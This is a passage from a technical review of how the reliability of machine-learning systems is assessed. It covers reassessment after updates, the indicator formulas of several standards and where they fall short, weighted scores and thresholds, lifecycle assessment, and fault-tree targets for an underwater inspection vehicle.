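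Suppose the old version is equally likely to never fail or to fail on 10% of demands, and that in the second case the update reduces the failure rate to 1%. The new version then passes 100 tests. An assessor who reuses the old version's distribution of failure rates reasons that a system with a 10% failure rate would almost certainly have failed by now, and expects a failure rate of about 0.0003%. But the update made failures rarer and so harder to detect. A system with a 1% failure rate has a 37% chance of passing all 100 tests, so the correct expectation is 0.27%, about a thousand times higher.

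The approach also requires a justification for the value of c. Littlewood and colleagues knew of no case in which anyone had estimated it numerically. For ordinary bug fixes, they suggest 50% as a cautious value, because repairs help more often than they harm. Adding a safety check around an unchanged system could justify a higher value. Retraining a neural network gives less support for a high value than either of these changes, because it can change answers unrelated to the original fault. Engineers can run the old and new versions on the same random sample of demands and look for new failures, but a small sample will miss rare ones.

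According to Littlewood and colleagues, the same mathematics should apply when a system stays the same but its environment changes, if the assessor has grounds to believe that the new environment is no more demanding. The builders of the Ariane 5 rocket held that belief when they reused a guidance component from Ariane 4, and they were wrong. It would be the same mistake to rely on the first bracket plant's record at the second plant, where the brackets are oilier.

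Companies that build products on a commercial language model often have the least information about what has changed. In an example from the ISO/IEC outline, a product always uses the latest version of the model. The updates generally improve performance, but some have changed the output format and broken the product. The developers do not know when the next update will come, so they have no basis for a high value of c. If the supplier allows it, they can stay on a fixed version until its replacement has passed their own tests. They can also decide beforehand which changes will require a new assessment.

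## Indicator systems and how they combine measurements

An assessor who decides that an update calls for a new assessment must then choose what to measure. Researchers often complain that there is no agreed list. In 2021, for example, Hong and colleagues found no universal metric for an algorithm's reliability. Engineering societies and government agencies have tried to address this with indicator systems, which are fixed lists of properties with formulas and sometimes weights, thresholds and grades.

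### Whether an agreed list exists

In *Quality Attributes and Practices of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2022) examined 34 earlier reviews, published up to March 2022, and extracted 21 quality attributes. Most of the research concerned a few attributes. Privacy appeared in 17 of the reviews, security in 13 and explainability in 10, but reliability in only three.

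Li and colleagues found ways of measuring only four of the 21 attributes (explainability, robustness, fairness and privacy). They found no AI-specific requirement for reliability, so they recommended the definition engineers already use for ordinary software.

These counts probably understate the work on reliability. Li and colleagues counted reviews rather than original studies, and they warn that inconsistent terms make any such search incomplete. For example, most studies of an AI system measure how well it predicts, but few mention robustness. Li and colleagues classify accuracy and similar scores as measures of robustness, which many other researchers would not do.

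### The published lists

One early list, *Quality elements and testing methods of machine learning model and system* (2019) from the China Electronics Standardization Association (CESA), has four main headings: functionality, reliability, efficiency and maintainability. The conference paper *Reliability Evaluation Methods of Deep Learning Algorithm in Computer Vision* (2020) proposed indicators for the data, the model and the operating framework (the software that runs the model). The framework indicators matter because a sound network can still fail if the software beneath it crashes or runs out of memory.

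The engineering association IEEE began work on a list in 2019 and published it in 2023 as *Recommended Practice for Framework and Process for Deep Learning Evaluation*, also known as IEEE 2841-2022. It combines an index system with an assessment process that runs from requirements to operation. Its stated aims are to shorten the development of deep learning algorithms and improve the software built on them (IEEE, 2023). These aims are closer to finding and removing faults than to forecasting how often a finished system will fail.

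China's national standard on the subject, *Artificial intelligence* (GB/T 45225, State Administration for Market Regulation, 2025), sets out an index system, assessment levels and an evaluation process. Its three annexes cover the choice of indicators and thresholds, the calculation of weights, and a worked case. All three are "informative", meaning they give guidance rather than requirements, and the standard itself is voluntary. Two assessors can therefore both follow it but use different weights and thresholds.

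Some standards list metrics specifically for large models. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Artificial intelligence—Large-scale model* (2025) groups its metrics into understanding and generation. IEEE's *Standard for Framework and Process for Large-Scale Deep Learning Model Evaluation* (2025) specifies the tasks that such models can support and the metrics for evaluating them. The planned ISO/IEC specification instead fits statistical models to failure records.

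The most detailed freely available list of indicators is in *Technical requirements for reliability of complex intelligent systems* (T/CICC 35012, 2025), from the Chinese Institute of Command and Control (CICC), a professional society. It divides a system into data, model and platform, much as the 2020 conference paper did. Of its 36 numbered formulas, three concern operation, seven concern data and 26 concern the model. The platform has only qualitative requirements, such as monitoring and automatic recovery.

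The lists do not agree on what belongs to reliability, as a comparison of three common measurements shows.

| Work | Accuracy | Robustness | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| CESA | Part of functionality | Part of reliability | Not listed |
| CICC | Part of model reliability | Part of model reliability | Named in the definition of model reliability, but without a formula |
| Corso | One of five parts of reliability | Two of the five parts | One of the five parts |

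A supplier could therefore improve its "reliability" under one list without changing it under another. The complaint that there is no agreed list is still correct, now because there are several lists.

### Failure indicators in T/CICC 35012

CICC's operational indicators come from traditional reliability engineering:

Mean time between failures = operating hours / number of failures

Probability of failure on demand = failed requests / all requests

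Operating hours exclude planned stops. If the bracket factory's system runs for 2,000 hours and stops unexpectedly four times, its mean time between failures is 500 hours.

That figure depends on what the factory counts as a failure. Suppose the belt carries 600 brackets an hour and the network misdirects 0.7% of them. If each misdirected bracket counts as a failure, there are 4.2 failures an hour, or about one every 14 minutes. CICC requires a uniform criterion for failures but leaves the choice to the user. It recommends the probability of failure on demand for software interfaces and batch jobs. An engineer could easily read both indicators as counting only crashes, not wrong labels.

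The third operational indicator, the cost of downtime, has the same weakness. It is the hours of downtime multiplied by the loss per hour, so misdirected brackets don't increase it as long as the belt keeps moving.

Among the model indicators, CICC lists a "task success ratio", written R(t), and describes it as the probability of running without failure from time 0 to time t. The formula, however, is

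R(t) = successful tasks / all tasks

If each bracket is a task, R(t) is 99.3%, but the chance of completing a hundred brackets without a failure is about one half. The formula matches its description only if one task means a whole period of length t. The list also includes a "task success rate" with the same formula.

A more useful indicator is the mean time between failures that the model causes. Comparing it with the figure for the whole system helps an engineer decide whether to retrain the network or repair the camera.

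None of the 36 formulas includes a confidence interval or a minimum number of tests, so a perfect record over 100 requests gets the same score as one over 10,000.

### Data coverage and distribution match

For data, CICC first measures how much of the range of possible conditions a dataset includes. The assessor divides each variable into bins, which splits the whole space into cells, and calculates

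Coverage = cells that contain at least one data point / all cells

Dividing two variables, such as brightness and oil film thickness, into ten bins each gives 100 cells, which a factory could reasonably try to fill with photographs. Dividing ten variables the same way gives ten billion cells, and a million photographs could fill at most 0.01% of them.

The assessor can also change the result by changing the bins. Two bins per variable give 2¹⁰, or 1,024 cells, which the same million photographs might fill completely. CICC does not fix the number of bins, so a coverage figure means little unless that number is reported with it. A practical alternative is to check every pair of variables. With ten bins per variable, ten variables form 45 pairs of 100 combinations each, or 4,500 in total. However, this check can miss a failure that requires glare, oil and a tilted bracket at once.

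Coverage also counts every cell equally. A cell that receives half of the factory's brackets adds no more to coverage than one that receives a bracket a year, or one that describes a physically impossible combination. Zhao and colleagues' cell-based method avoids this problem because it weights cells by use.

CICC has three further indicators for comparing the data with a target distribution, which could be the operational profile. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is

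D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · log[P(x) / Q(x)]

where P is the target distribution and Q is the distribution in the sample. It is zero when the two match. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic suits a single numerical variable, such as brightness:

D = largest value of |F(sample) − F(target)|

where F is the share of values at or below a given point. The chi-square statistic compares counts by category:

χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E

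where O is the observed count in a category and E is the expected count.

Suppose the second plant tests the network on photographs from the first. Clean brackets make up 95% of the photographs but 91% of the plant's production, and oily ones 0.5% instead of 4.5%. With natural logarithms, the divergence is

0.91 × ln(0.91/0.95) + 0.045 × ln(0.045/0.005) = 0.06

The test would suggest a failure rate of 0.7%, when the true rate at the second plant is 4.7%.

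If dented brackets rather than oily ones made up 0.5% of the photographs and 4.5% of production, the divergence would again be 0.06. But the network labels clean and dented brackets correctly, so this mismatch would not affect the estimated failure rate. The divergence measures how far the data are from the target without accounting for whether the difference matters for this network, or how much.

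The chi-square statistic also grows with the size of the sample. For the second plant's oily brackets, a test of 1,000 photographs gives about 37, and a test of 10,000 with the same proportions gives about 373. Without a stated sample size and threshold, a buyer cannot tell which supplier's data match better.

All three indicators are still useful because they require the assessor to write down the target distribution. If the target includes 1% painted brackets and the sample has none, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is infinite, so the omission is hard to overlook. The indicators do not reveal kinds of bracket that are missing from both distributions.

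### A data accuracy formula that measures spread

CICC describes another data indicator as measuring how closely data agree with the true value. Its formula is the variance:

σ² = (1/n) Σ (x − μ)²

where μ is the mean of the data. Variance measures how far values lie from their own average, which may be far from the truth.

Suppose a hole has a true diameter of 10.0 mm. A badly adjusted gauge that reads 10.5 mm three times has a variance of zero, the best possible score, while a good gauge that reads 9.9, 10.0 and 10.1 mm has a variance of about 0.007. Replacing the mean μ in the variance formula with the true diameter gives the mean squared error, which is 0.25 for the bad gauge and about 0.007 for the good one.

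Mistaking low variance for a sign of accurate data could also conflict with the coverage indicator. A dataset with brackets of many sizes has high coverage and high variance, so an assessor who made this mistake would mark it down for its variety.

The remaining two data indicators concern record-keeping. Traceability is the share of data items with a complete history of versions and processing. Independence is the overlap between two datasets:

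Overlap = items in both sets / items in the smaller set

The overlap measure detects copied files, but it treats two photographs of the same cracked bracket as different items. If one is in the training set and the other is in the test set, the overlap is zero even though the network was trained on an image of that crack. CICC warns about this problem elsewhere and advises separating data by time or by subject. The factory can follow this advice by counting brackets instead of photographs.

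### Model indicators

Most of CICC's model indicators are standard scores for particular tasks. Classifiers are scored on accuracy, precision, recall and the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of brackets labelled "defective" that are defective, and recall is the share of defective brackets that the network detects. These two are more informative than accuracy when defects are rare. In the first plant, a network that labelled everything "good" would have an accuracy of 95.5% and a recall of zero.

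Other formulas cover numerical predictions, clustering and ranked search results. CICC's formula for recall among the top K results is wrong. It divides the number of relevant results found by K rather than by the total number of relevant results, which makes recall identical to precision. If a search returns 5 relevant documents in its top 10 and 50 relevant documents exist, the correct recall is 10%, but CICC's formula gives 50%.

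The four robustness indicators are more carefully designed:

- accuracy under one specified disturbance;
- average accuracy over several disturbances;
- the share of inputs that the model gets right under every disturbance;
- the drop from ordinary accuracy to the average disturbed accuracy.

The share of inputs that a network gets right under every disturbance helps show whether the same inputs fail each time, which average accuracy does not. Suppose a network gets 90% of photographs right with blur and 90% right with glare. If the same photographs fail both tests, 90% pass both. If no photograph fails both, only 80% pass both. In the first case, engineers can study a group of difficult photographs, while in the second, the network has separate weaknesses to blur and to glare.

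The average has the same weakness as other corruption scores, since the user chooses the disturbances and all of them count equally. Suppliers' figures are therefore comparable only if the suppliers applied the same disturbances at the same strength to the same inputs.

Even the choice between a drop and a ratio can reverse a ranking. If one model's accuracy falls from 98% to 90% and another's falls from 50% to 45%, the second has the smaller drop (5 points against 8), but the first has the better ratio because it keeps 92% of its accuracy while the second keeps 90%.

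### Five properties in one score

CICC gives no weights, grades or numerical thresholds, so a user ends up with a page of separate figures. Corso shows one way to combine such figures. The Stanford team behind the study converted five properties into scores from 0 to 1 and took a weighted average:

Holistic reliability = Σ weight × score

The table applies their formulas to invented measurements.

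| Property | Formula for the score | Measurements | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy on data like the training data | 90% | 0.90 |
| Robustness to distribution shift | Average of accuracy on each shifted dataset / ordinary accuracy | 81%, 72% and 63% | 0.80 |
| Adversarial robustness | Accuracy under attack / ordinary accuracy | 18% | 0.20 |
| Calibration | 1 − average calibration error / 0.5 | 10% | 0.80 |
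| Detection of unfamiliar inputs | Average AUROC of four detectors | 0.75 | 0.75 |

With equal weights, which the team used throughout, the overall score is 0.69.

The division by 0.5 in the calibration formula comes from an extreme case, a two-label classifier that is right half of the time and assigns 100% confidence to every prediction. The divisor also affects how much calibration counts toward the overall score. If the team had divided by 0.25 instead, the model in the table would score 0.60 for calibration and 0.65 overall. Properties with equal weights can therefore differ in influence, because influence also depends on the scale of each property's score.

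A useless model can do well on this score. Suppose a task has two equally common labels, and a classifier gives the same answer with 50% confidence for every input. Its accuracy is 0.5. An attack cannot lower that accuracy, and neither can a shift that keeps the labels balanced, so both robustness scores are 1. Its calibration score is 1 because its confidence matches its accuracy, and its detection score is 0.5 because its detectors do no better than chance. The average is 0.80, well above the 0.69 of the working model in the table.

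Corso acknowledges that averaging loses detail, that the score is not comprehensive, and that the application should determine the weights. Requiring a minimum accuracy would exclude the useless classifier.

### Which properties moved together

The Stanford team applied the score to over 500 models on three tasks: recognising 182 animal species in photographs from automatic cameras, classifying land use in satellite images, and detecting breast cancer in tissue images. The shifted data included both real changes, such as new camera locations, later years and different hospitals, and artificial corruptions. The attacks could change each pixel value by up to 3 levels out of 255.

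On the animal and satellite tasks, models with higher ordinary accuracy also tended to have higher accuracy on shifted data, but this relationship was much weaker on the cancer task. The team therefore scored robustness as a ratio to separate it from ordinary accuracy. Performance on one kind of shift was a weaker predictor of performance on another.

The five scores had little correlation with one another, except in a few cases that seemed specific to one dataset. Most training techniques improved only one score. For example, adding edited copies of the training images made models more robust to small shifts but did not clearly improve their calibration or their ability to detect unfamiliar inputs.

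Two techniques had broader benefits. One was adapting a large pretrained model, already trained on other data, to the task. The other was combining several different models in an ensemble. In *Why Improving AI Reliability Metrics May Not Lead to Reliability*, a summary for policymakers from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, the Stanford team report that starting from a pretrained model could raise the overall score by more than 10%, mainly through better robustness.

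The team's accounts differ slightly on how ordinary accuracy changed. According to the CSET summary, it fell by a small amount, while Corso reports in another summary that the best adapted models improved on all five properties in the animal task. Both can be true, since the best models may gain accuracy even if the typical one loses a little, and an overall score would not show that loss.

### How weights change the winner

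Suppose a buyer compares two models on four scores. Operation here means the share of scheduled time for which the system runs.

| | Accuracy | Robustness | Calibration | Operation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 | |
| Model B | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | |
| **First set of weights** | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | A 0.812, B 0.820 |
| **Second set of weights** | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | A 0.860, B 0.825 |

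The first set of weights favours Model B and the second favours Model A. If the weights for calibration and operation stay at 0.2 and 0.1, the two models tie when accuracy has a weight of about 0.42 and robustness about 0.28. Changing the accuracy weight from 0.40 to 0.44 is enough to change which model ranks first, and few buyers could justify choosing one of those weights over the other.

For accuracy and robustness, the operational profile can settle the question. Suppose the robustness score is the share of disturbed photographs that a model labels correctly. The overall success rate is then

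(1 − d) × accuracy + d × robustness

where d is the share of photographs with such disturbances in use. If that share is 5%, Model A succeeds on 95.6% of photographs and Model B on 84.8%. If it is 40%, Model A succeeds on 78.8% and Model B on 83.0%. They tie at about 30%. The buyer can look for the answer in the factory's own photographs instead of asking a committee how important robustness is.

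Dong and colleagues, who also weight robustness evidence by use, summarise reliability as generalisability multiplied by robustness. Generalisability is how well the network handles new inputs from the operational profile. Because the two factors are multiplied, a high value for one cannot offset a very low value for the other, as it could in a weighted sum.

Calibration and running time are harder to include in this calculation. Better calibration prevents failures only if somebody acts on the confidence scores, for instance by rechecking doubtful brackets. An hour of downtime may be harmless if the belt stops too, or expensive if brackets pass unchecked. A buyer can estimate both effects in failures or in money, but a general weight of 0.2 or 0.1 does not reflect either.

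### Thresholds and grades

A minimum threshold for each indicator keeps a strong score from offsetting a weak one. If the buyer requires at least 0.80 for accuracy and 0.70 for robustness, Model B passes and Model A fails, whichever weights the buyer prefers. If the buyer requires 0.90 for accuracy, both fail, though a weighted sum would still rank one of them first.

A threshold can also separate models whose scores differ only by chance. If it is set at 0.70, a model with a robustness of 0.69 fails and one with 0.70 passes. The buyer should therefore compare the threshold with the lower end of the confidence interval, which gives suppliers a reason to run larger tests.

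Adding thresholds also makes a good model more likely to fail. If it has a 5% chance of narrowly failing each of ten independent tests, it has a 40% chance of failing at least one. An assessor who wants to allow retests has to set the rules for them beforehand, as with any test plan.

A threshold that works for one purpose may be misleading for another. CESA compares training and test data with the population stability index:

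PSI = Σ (p − q) · ln(p / q)

where p is a category's share of the test data and q is its share of the training data. CESA treats a value below 0.1 as very stable and one above 0.25 as poor. If the training photographs come from the first bracket plant and the test photographs from the second, the index for the kinds of bracket is 0.09. By CESA's threshold the two datasets match very well, yet the network fails almost seven times as often on the second.

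Converting scores to grades loses more detail. If a grade of "high" starts at 0.90, models scoring 0.90 and 0.99 receive the same grade, while one scoring 0.89 receives a lower one. Yet if the scores are success rates, the model scoring 0.90 fails ten times as often as the one scoring 0.99. Grades are easier to put on a label, but a buyer needs the underlying figures to estimate failures.

The buyer can combine thresholds and weights by first rejecting any model that misses an essential minimum and then using a weighted score to choose among the rest. Trying several reasonable sets of weights shows whether the choice depends on them, as it does in the example above.

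### What indicator systems contribute

The Stanford results are a good reason to use a list. If the five properties rarely improve together, a developer cannot assume from high accuracy that calibration or robustness is also good. A list makes it harder to forget a property or to report only the flattering ones.

A list of indicators also gives buyers and suppliers common terms. Without one, a supplier can choose its own tests and call the result reliability. With one, a hospital or factory can name the indicators in its invitation to tender and require every supplier to use the same formulas. This works only if the invitation also fixes the test data, the disturbances, the bins and the definition of failure, which CICC's list does not specify. Small buyers may not have the expertise to choose these, and a worked case like the one in GB/T 45225 may help them more than another formula.

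CSET's summary argues against a single technical specification or test procedure for reliability, because the properties that matter depend on the use. For example, resistance to altered images matters more for content moderation than for most medical scanning. Defenders of indicator systems can reply that a list of indicators need not be a single test. CESA tells users to select the indicators that suit their model, and GB/T 45225 has an annex on selection. However, results become less comparable as users get more freedom to choose indicators.

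Selecting indicators can also become a formality, as CESA's own worked examples show. For a network that helps diagnose epilepsy from recorded conversations, the required accuracy is over 90%, but the requirement for resisting noise and attacks is only that training converges and the output is normal. A network could meet this requirement while misdiagnosing every noisy recording. In the second example, a system that tracks objects in video, 13 of 27 rows have "none" for both the test and the requirement. These rows include fault tolerance and recovery, two of the three parts of reliability in CESA's list.

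Numerical requirements are not immune to this problem. To measure what it calls adversarial resistance, CESA suggests adding random noise to 20% of the test examples and recording the fall in accuracy. If a model gets 95% of clean examples right and 45% of noisy ones, its accuracy on the mixture is

0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 45% = 85%

The recorded fall is 10 points, but the fall on the noisy examples is 50. Random noise is also a poor substitute for an attack, as Wang and colleagues' results show.

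An association could fix most of these faults by redrafting its standard, for example to replace the variance with the mean squared error, require confidence intervals and forbid "normal output" as a criterion. These changes would not show whether systems with better indicator scores fail less often in use, and neither the CICC standard nor the CESA standard includes data on this.

### Evidence that indicators predict failures

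The evidence for individual indicators is mixed. On two of the Stanford team's three tasks, ordinary accuracy was a helpful guide to accuracy at new locations or in later years, which resembles a change in use. On the cancer task, it was a poor guide to accuracy at a new hospital. The evidence on neuron coverage was mostly negative. Lee's warning sign for falling conformal coverage worked better for boosted trees than for neural networks, so an indicator that works for one kind of model may not work for another.

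The five properties are nearly independent, which supports measuring many properties but is also a reason to doubt that any list is long enough. According to CSET's summary, the Stanford team infers that if improving one measured property seldom improves the others, it may not improve unmeasured ones either, including performance in the real world.

A supplier with many customers could test a whole indicator system directly. Suppose it installs bracket networks in 30 factories and records every indicator beforehand. Over the next six months, each factory rechecks a random sample of 2,000 brackets. At a failure rate of 0.7%, each sample would contain about 14 failures. The supplier can then see whether the networks with better scores had fewer failures.

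The most informative test would compare the indicators with a simpler forecast, the error rate on a random sample of each factory's own brackets. If the indicators predict failures better than that forecast, a statistical model can also use the data to estimate how much weight each indicator should have. The supplier should check those weights on factories whose data it did not use to estimate them, since 30 factories are too few to estimate 36 weights reliably. If the indicators do not predict failures better, they may still help engineers find the cause of a failure, but a buyer would learn more about future failures from the random sample.

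## Assessment from requirements to retirement

Testing the network on a random sample of a factory's own brackets shows how often that version fails today, under the current definition of failure. The test misses some problems. Suppose the specification tells inspectors to reject cracks longer than 5 mm, but brackets with 3 mm cracks break in use. The inspectors label brackets with the shorter cracks "good", the network does the same, and the test counts those classifications as correct. If engineers took all the training and test photographs in summer, neither set shows the condensation that forms on cold steel in winter. A network that passed its test on steel brackets may also later have to sort aluminium ones.

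Even when a final test exposes a problem, it may do so too late. A factory that discovers the condensation failures just before launch has already bought its cameras and may have to wait months for suitable training photographs.

Lifecycle assessment gathers evidence from the first requirements to retirement. *A Life Cycle for Trustworthy and Safe Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Levene, Adel and colleagues, 2024) divides the work into three layers. Risk analysis produces a register of what could go wrong, software engineering produces the system, and measurement checks the system against metrics chosen for its use. Work can move between layers in either direction, since a change in one may affect the others. For example, a report that a bracket with a 3 mm crack had broken would change the risk register, then the labels, then the network and its tests.

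Tests at different stages of development serve different purposes. The Australian government's guidance *Evaluate* recommends continuous testing but distinguishes a formal phase, in which testers freeze the version of the system and use the results to decide whether to deploy it. Earlier tests help engineers improve the design, but they are run on versions that no customer will use.

### What each stage can establish

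IEEE's recommended practice covers four stages, which it calls demand, design, implementation and operation. CICC has seven, including separate stages for deployment, re-evaluation and retirement. It lists activities for each stage without tying them to claims. The last column of the table gives the claim that each kind of evidence could reasonably support.

| CICC stage | Evidence | Claim it can support |
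|---|---|---|
| Concept | Task definition, limits of use, feasibility study, initial risk assessment | The definition of failure matches the harm that matters to users |
| Design and development | Records of data collection, labelling, training and software settings | The data cover the intended uses, and others can reproduce the model |
| Verification and validation | Results for accuracy, robustness and calibration; integration, stress and user acceptance tests | This version fails no more often than a stated rate under the tested conditions |
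| Deployment | Tests on the target hardware, trials of returning to an earlier version | The installed system behaves like the tested one |
| Operation | Logs, failure counts, alarms for changed data | The claim still holds in current use |
| Re-evaluation | Analysis of changed data and lost performance, comparison of versions | The old claim still applies, or a new one can replace it |
| Retirement | Inventory of dependent systems, withdrawal of access, archived records | Nothing still depends on the system |

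Only the verification and operation stages produce failure rates, while the other stages support the assumptions behind them. For example, labelling records help justify the error rate assumed for the oracle, and the concept documents explain why a 3 mm crack does or does not count as a failure.

Engineers often compress a network to fit a small computer by storing its weights with fewer digits or removing some of them. Either step can change the network's answers, so earlier test results may no longer hold. Suppose the bracket network fails on 0.7% of photographs before compression, and compression changes 0.5% of its labels. If every change is for the worse, the failure rate rises to 1.2%. The factory can check this by running both versions on 10,000 unlabelled photographs and inspecting only the 50 or so on which they disagree. CICC suggests a similar check for new models, comparing them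 with the old ones on copies of live requests.

Retirement matters because other systems may still use a network's outputs. If a program that orders spare parts reads the network's daily defect count and the network is switched off, the program could treat the missing count as zero. CICC's retirement activities include auditing such dependencies, securely disposing of or archiving data, and closing accounts. Archived failure records may also help an assessor judge the replacement.

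An organisation needs a reliability target, because CICC does not set a required result for these activities. Without a target, the organisation could complete all of them and still not know whether its system is reliable enough.

### Deriving a target for the learned component

Dong and colleagues observe that a neural network can cause a physical accident only through the machine it is part of, so the target has to come from what the whole machine must achieve. Their main example is an underwater vehicle that inspects pipelines and power cables without a human pilot. The procedure has six steps.

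1. List the properties that owners, operators and regulators want. For the vehicle, these include missing no key asset, avoiding collisions, keeping a safe distance from each asset and docking safely.
2. Look for hazards with a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a structured brainstorming method from the chemical industry. Specialists go through the connections between components and ask what would happen if the data arrived too late, had the wrong value or did not arrive. A wrong value from the object detector can come from a misclassification and can lead to erratic navigation or a collision. The specialists also propose remedies, such as acoustic guidance or keeping the maximum safe distance when the detector is uncertain. A remedy may require new safety properties, in which case they repeat the study.
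3. Write out the chain of events from each cause to its consequence, such as from a misclassified asset to the loss of a safe distance.
4. Join the chains into a fault tree. An OR gate means that any one of several events is enough to cause the next, and an AND gate means that all of them must occur.
5. Set a tolerable probability for the event at the top of the tree, then try different failure probabilities for the components until a practical combination meets it. The learned component's share becomes its target.
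6. Assess the component against its target. If it falls short, retrain it or improve another part of the machine.

In Step 5, someone must decide how safe is safe enough. Dong and colleagues describe several principles for making this decision. French railway law requires a new technical system to be at least as safe as comparable existing ones, and American regulators require some new medical devices to be substantially equivalent to one already on the market. A British principle requires operators to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, given the cost and effort.

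Dong and colleagues found no accepted practice for certifying systems with learned components, and they favour comparing such systems with average human performance. For the underwater vehicle, the comparison would be with human divers and the operators of remotely controlled robots. They had too few records of how often those people fail, so they did not set a numerical target. They urge manufacturers and operators to start collecting the data.

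### From a classification error to a system failure

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the vehicle passes ten objects per mission and misclassifies 0.8% of them. One misclassification in five is dangerous, such as mistaking a gas pipe for a floating ball that the vehicle may approach closely. A sonar stops the vehicle in 95% of the dangerous cases. Separately, faults in the control system cause the vehicle to lose its safe distance in 0.02% of missions.

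| Event | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous misclassification of one object | 0.008 × 0.2 | 0.16% |
| At least one in a mission | 10 × 0.0016 | about 1.6% |
| And the sonar fails to stop the vehicle | 0.016 × 0.05 | 0.08% |
| Or the control system fails | 0.0008 + 0.0002 | 0.10% |

Adding the probabilities is accurate enough here because the events are rare. The vehicle loses its safe distance in about one mission in 1,000, although the network misclassifies one object in 125. Working backwards from the same target gives the component's requirement:

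Allowed dangerous error rate = (system target − control failure rate) / (objects per mission × share the sonar misses)

= (0.001 − 0.0002) / (10 × 0.05) = 0.0016

To support this limit with 95% confidence, the tester must test 1,871 representative objects without a dangerous error. Without the sonar, the limit would be 20 times stricter, and the test would need about 37,400 objects. Testing the whole vehicle directly would take 2,995 missions without a loss of safe distance.

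The saving depends on evidence about the sonar. CICC recommends deliberately introducing faults and recording how often the system detects them and how quickly it recovers. For the sonar, the team could feed the path planner false labels in a test tank and count how often the vehicle stops in time. If the limits for the classifier and the sonar each have 95% confidence, the guaranteed confidence that both are right may be only 90%. The tree also has to be complete, because the calculated risk leaves out any hazard that nobody thought of.

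A further difficulty is that one condition can defeat both the camera and the sonar. Suppose one dangerous misclassification in ten happens in a cloud of bubbles, where the sonar misses half of the objects instead of 5%. Its average miss rate becomes

0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.095

and the vehicle's failure rate rises from 0.10% to 0.17%. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. A sonar test in clear water would not reveal it.

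The same problem limits the benefit of using two networks. For critical tasks, CICC calls for redundant or differently designed models. Suppose each of two networks misses 1% of assets, and the vehicle keeps its distance if either recognises one. With independent errors, both would miss an asset 0.01% of the time. If a tenth of each network's misses have a shared cause, such as an object absent from both training sets, the figure is

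0.001 + 0.009² = 0.00108

or about 0.11%, 11 times as high. The vehicle will also keep away from more harmless objects, because either network can raise a false alarm.

### Several images per decision

A vehicle usually sees an object in many successive images, and the effect on reliability depends on how it uses them. Suppose the network mislabels 5% of single images and the vehicle takes a majority vote of three. If the errors are independent, the vote is wrong with probability

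3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.007

or 0.7%. But an object half-buried in silt may look wrong in every image. If the network always mislabels 2% of objects, and independent errors on the rest bring the single-image rate to 5%, the vote is wrong for 2.3% of objects. Further images would bring that rate closer to 2% but not below it.

More images increase the risk when a single error can cause a failure. If errors are independent and occur in 0.1% of images, a vehicle that swerves after a single false obstacle detection will swerve needlessly for about 3% of the objects it sees in 30 images.

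Dong and colleagues define one input as the image in which an object first becomes large enough to detect, so they do not count near-identical images as separate evidence. Their estimate therefore concerns the first classification of each object. An assessor needs another model to work out how often the vehicle's final decision is wrong.

### The assurance case

An assurance case is a structured argument that links a claim about a system to the evidence and assumptions behind it. Regulators in some safety-critical industries, including British nuclear energy, require one for safety. Dong and colleagues build theirs from claims, arguments and evidence, starting with the broadest claim:

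- The vehicle is acceptably safe. Because "acceptably safe" is vague, they replace it with the claim that the vehicle meets all its safety requirements. This needs a supporting claim that the requirements are clear, complete and valid.
- Each component meets its share of the numerical requirements. This depends on the fault tree being adequate.
- The object detector classifies objects correctly, locates them accurately, detects them in time and keeps track of them.
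- For classification, the upper bound on the probability of a safety-related error, at a stated confidence, is no higher than the target.
- The evidence for that bound comes from the cell-based method. Each of its assumptions, such as that the recorded images represent future use, becomes a claim that needs its own support.

This structure makes missing evidence easier to find. Dong and colleagues developed the argument for classification but left the detector's other three tasks for future work. That gap matters because a vehicle that correctly identifies a pipeline but places it two metres too far away could still hit it.

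### Results for the underwater vehicle

Dong and colleagues tested the approach on a simulated vehicle in a virtual wave tank that contained six objects, including a pipe, an oil barrel and a docking cage. They trained the detector, a 2018 network called YOLOv3, on images from a larger virtual pool to keep it from overfitting to the tank. Random disturbances made each mission different.

They compared ordinary training with adversarial training, which uses images altered to cause errors. They also tried both on a real wheeled robot that recognised five traffic signs. The table gives average precision on test images. This score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of objects a detector finds with the share of its detections that are right.

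| Detector | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Underwater vehicle, all objects | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Underwater vehicle, docking cage | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| Wheeled robot, all signs | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| Wheeled robot, one-way sign | 0.99 | 0.52 |

For the underwater vehicle, adversarial training lowered the estimated probability of misclassification even though average precision fell. For the wheeled robot, average precision fell further, and Dong and colleagues concluded that adversarial training may have harmed reliability. Adversarial training improved robustness and reduced average precision on both machines, so a developer who looked at only one of these measures would not have seen that its effect on reliability might differ between them.

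These results do not show that either machine is safe enough, because there was no target to compare the results with. Dong and colleagues also removed images with more than one label, because their method needs a single correct label for each region of the input space. The estimates may therefore not apply to a real inspection site, where several objects may be in view at once. The case is better evidence that engineers can carry out the procedure than that the vehicle is reliable.

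### Machine learning in aviation

Aviation regulators rely more on the development process. In November 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first regulatory proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07, for public comment. The proposal followed 2024 guidance that set out a "learning assurance" process. Developers define the component's requirements and operating conditions, then check the data, the training and the trained model. They check the model again after converting it for the aircraft's hardware, to guard against the compression problem described above.

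EASA's process and Dong and colleagues' framework both begin with requirements for the whole system, but they treat design errors differently. Aviation standards for conventional software require stricter development and checking where the consequences of failure are worse, and do not assign design errors a failure probability. Dong and colleagues give misclassification a probability in the fault tree, as they would for a hardware failure.

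A number is more useful when testing can support it, as with the 1,871 objects in the example. For the most critical aircraft functions, where the limit is about one catastrophic failure per billion hours, no feasible test can support such a number. EASA dealt with this partly by limiting its 2024 guidance to systems that assist people or share tasks with them, leaving more autonomous ones for later.

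### A research agenda for language-model services

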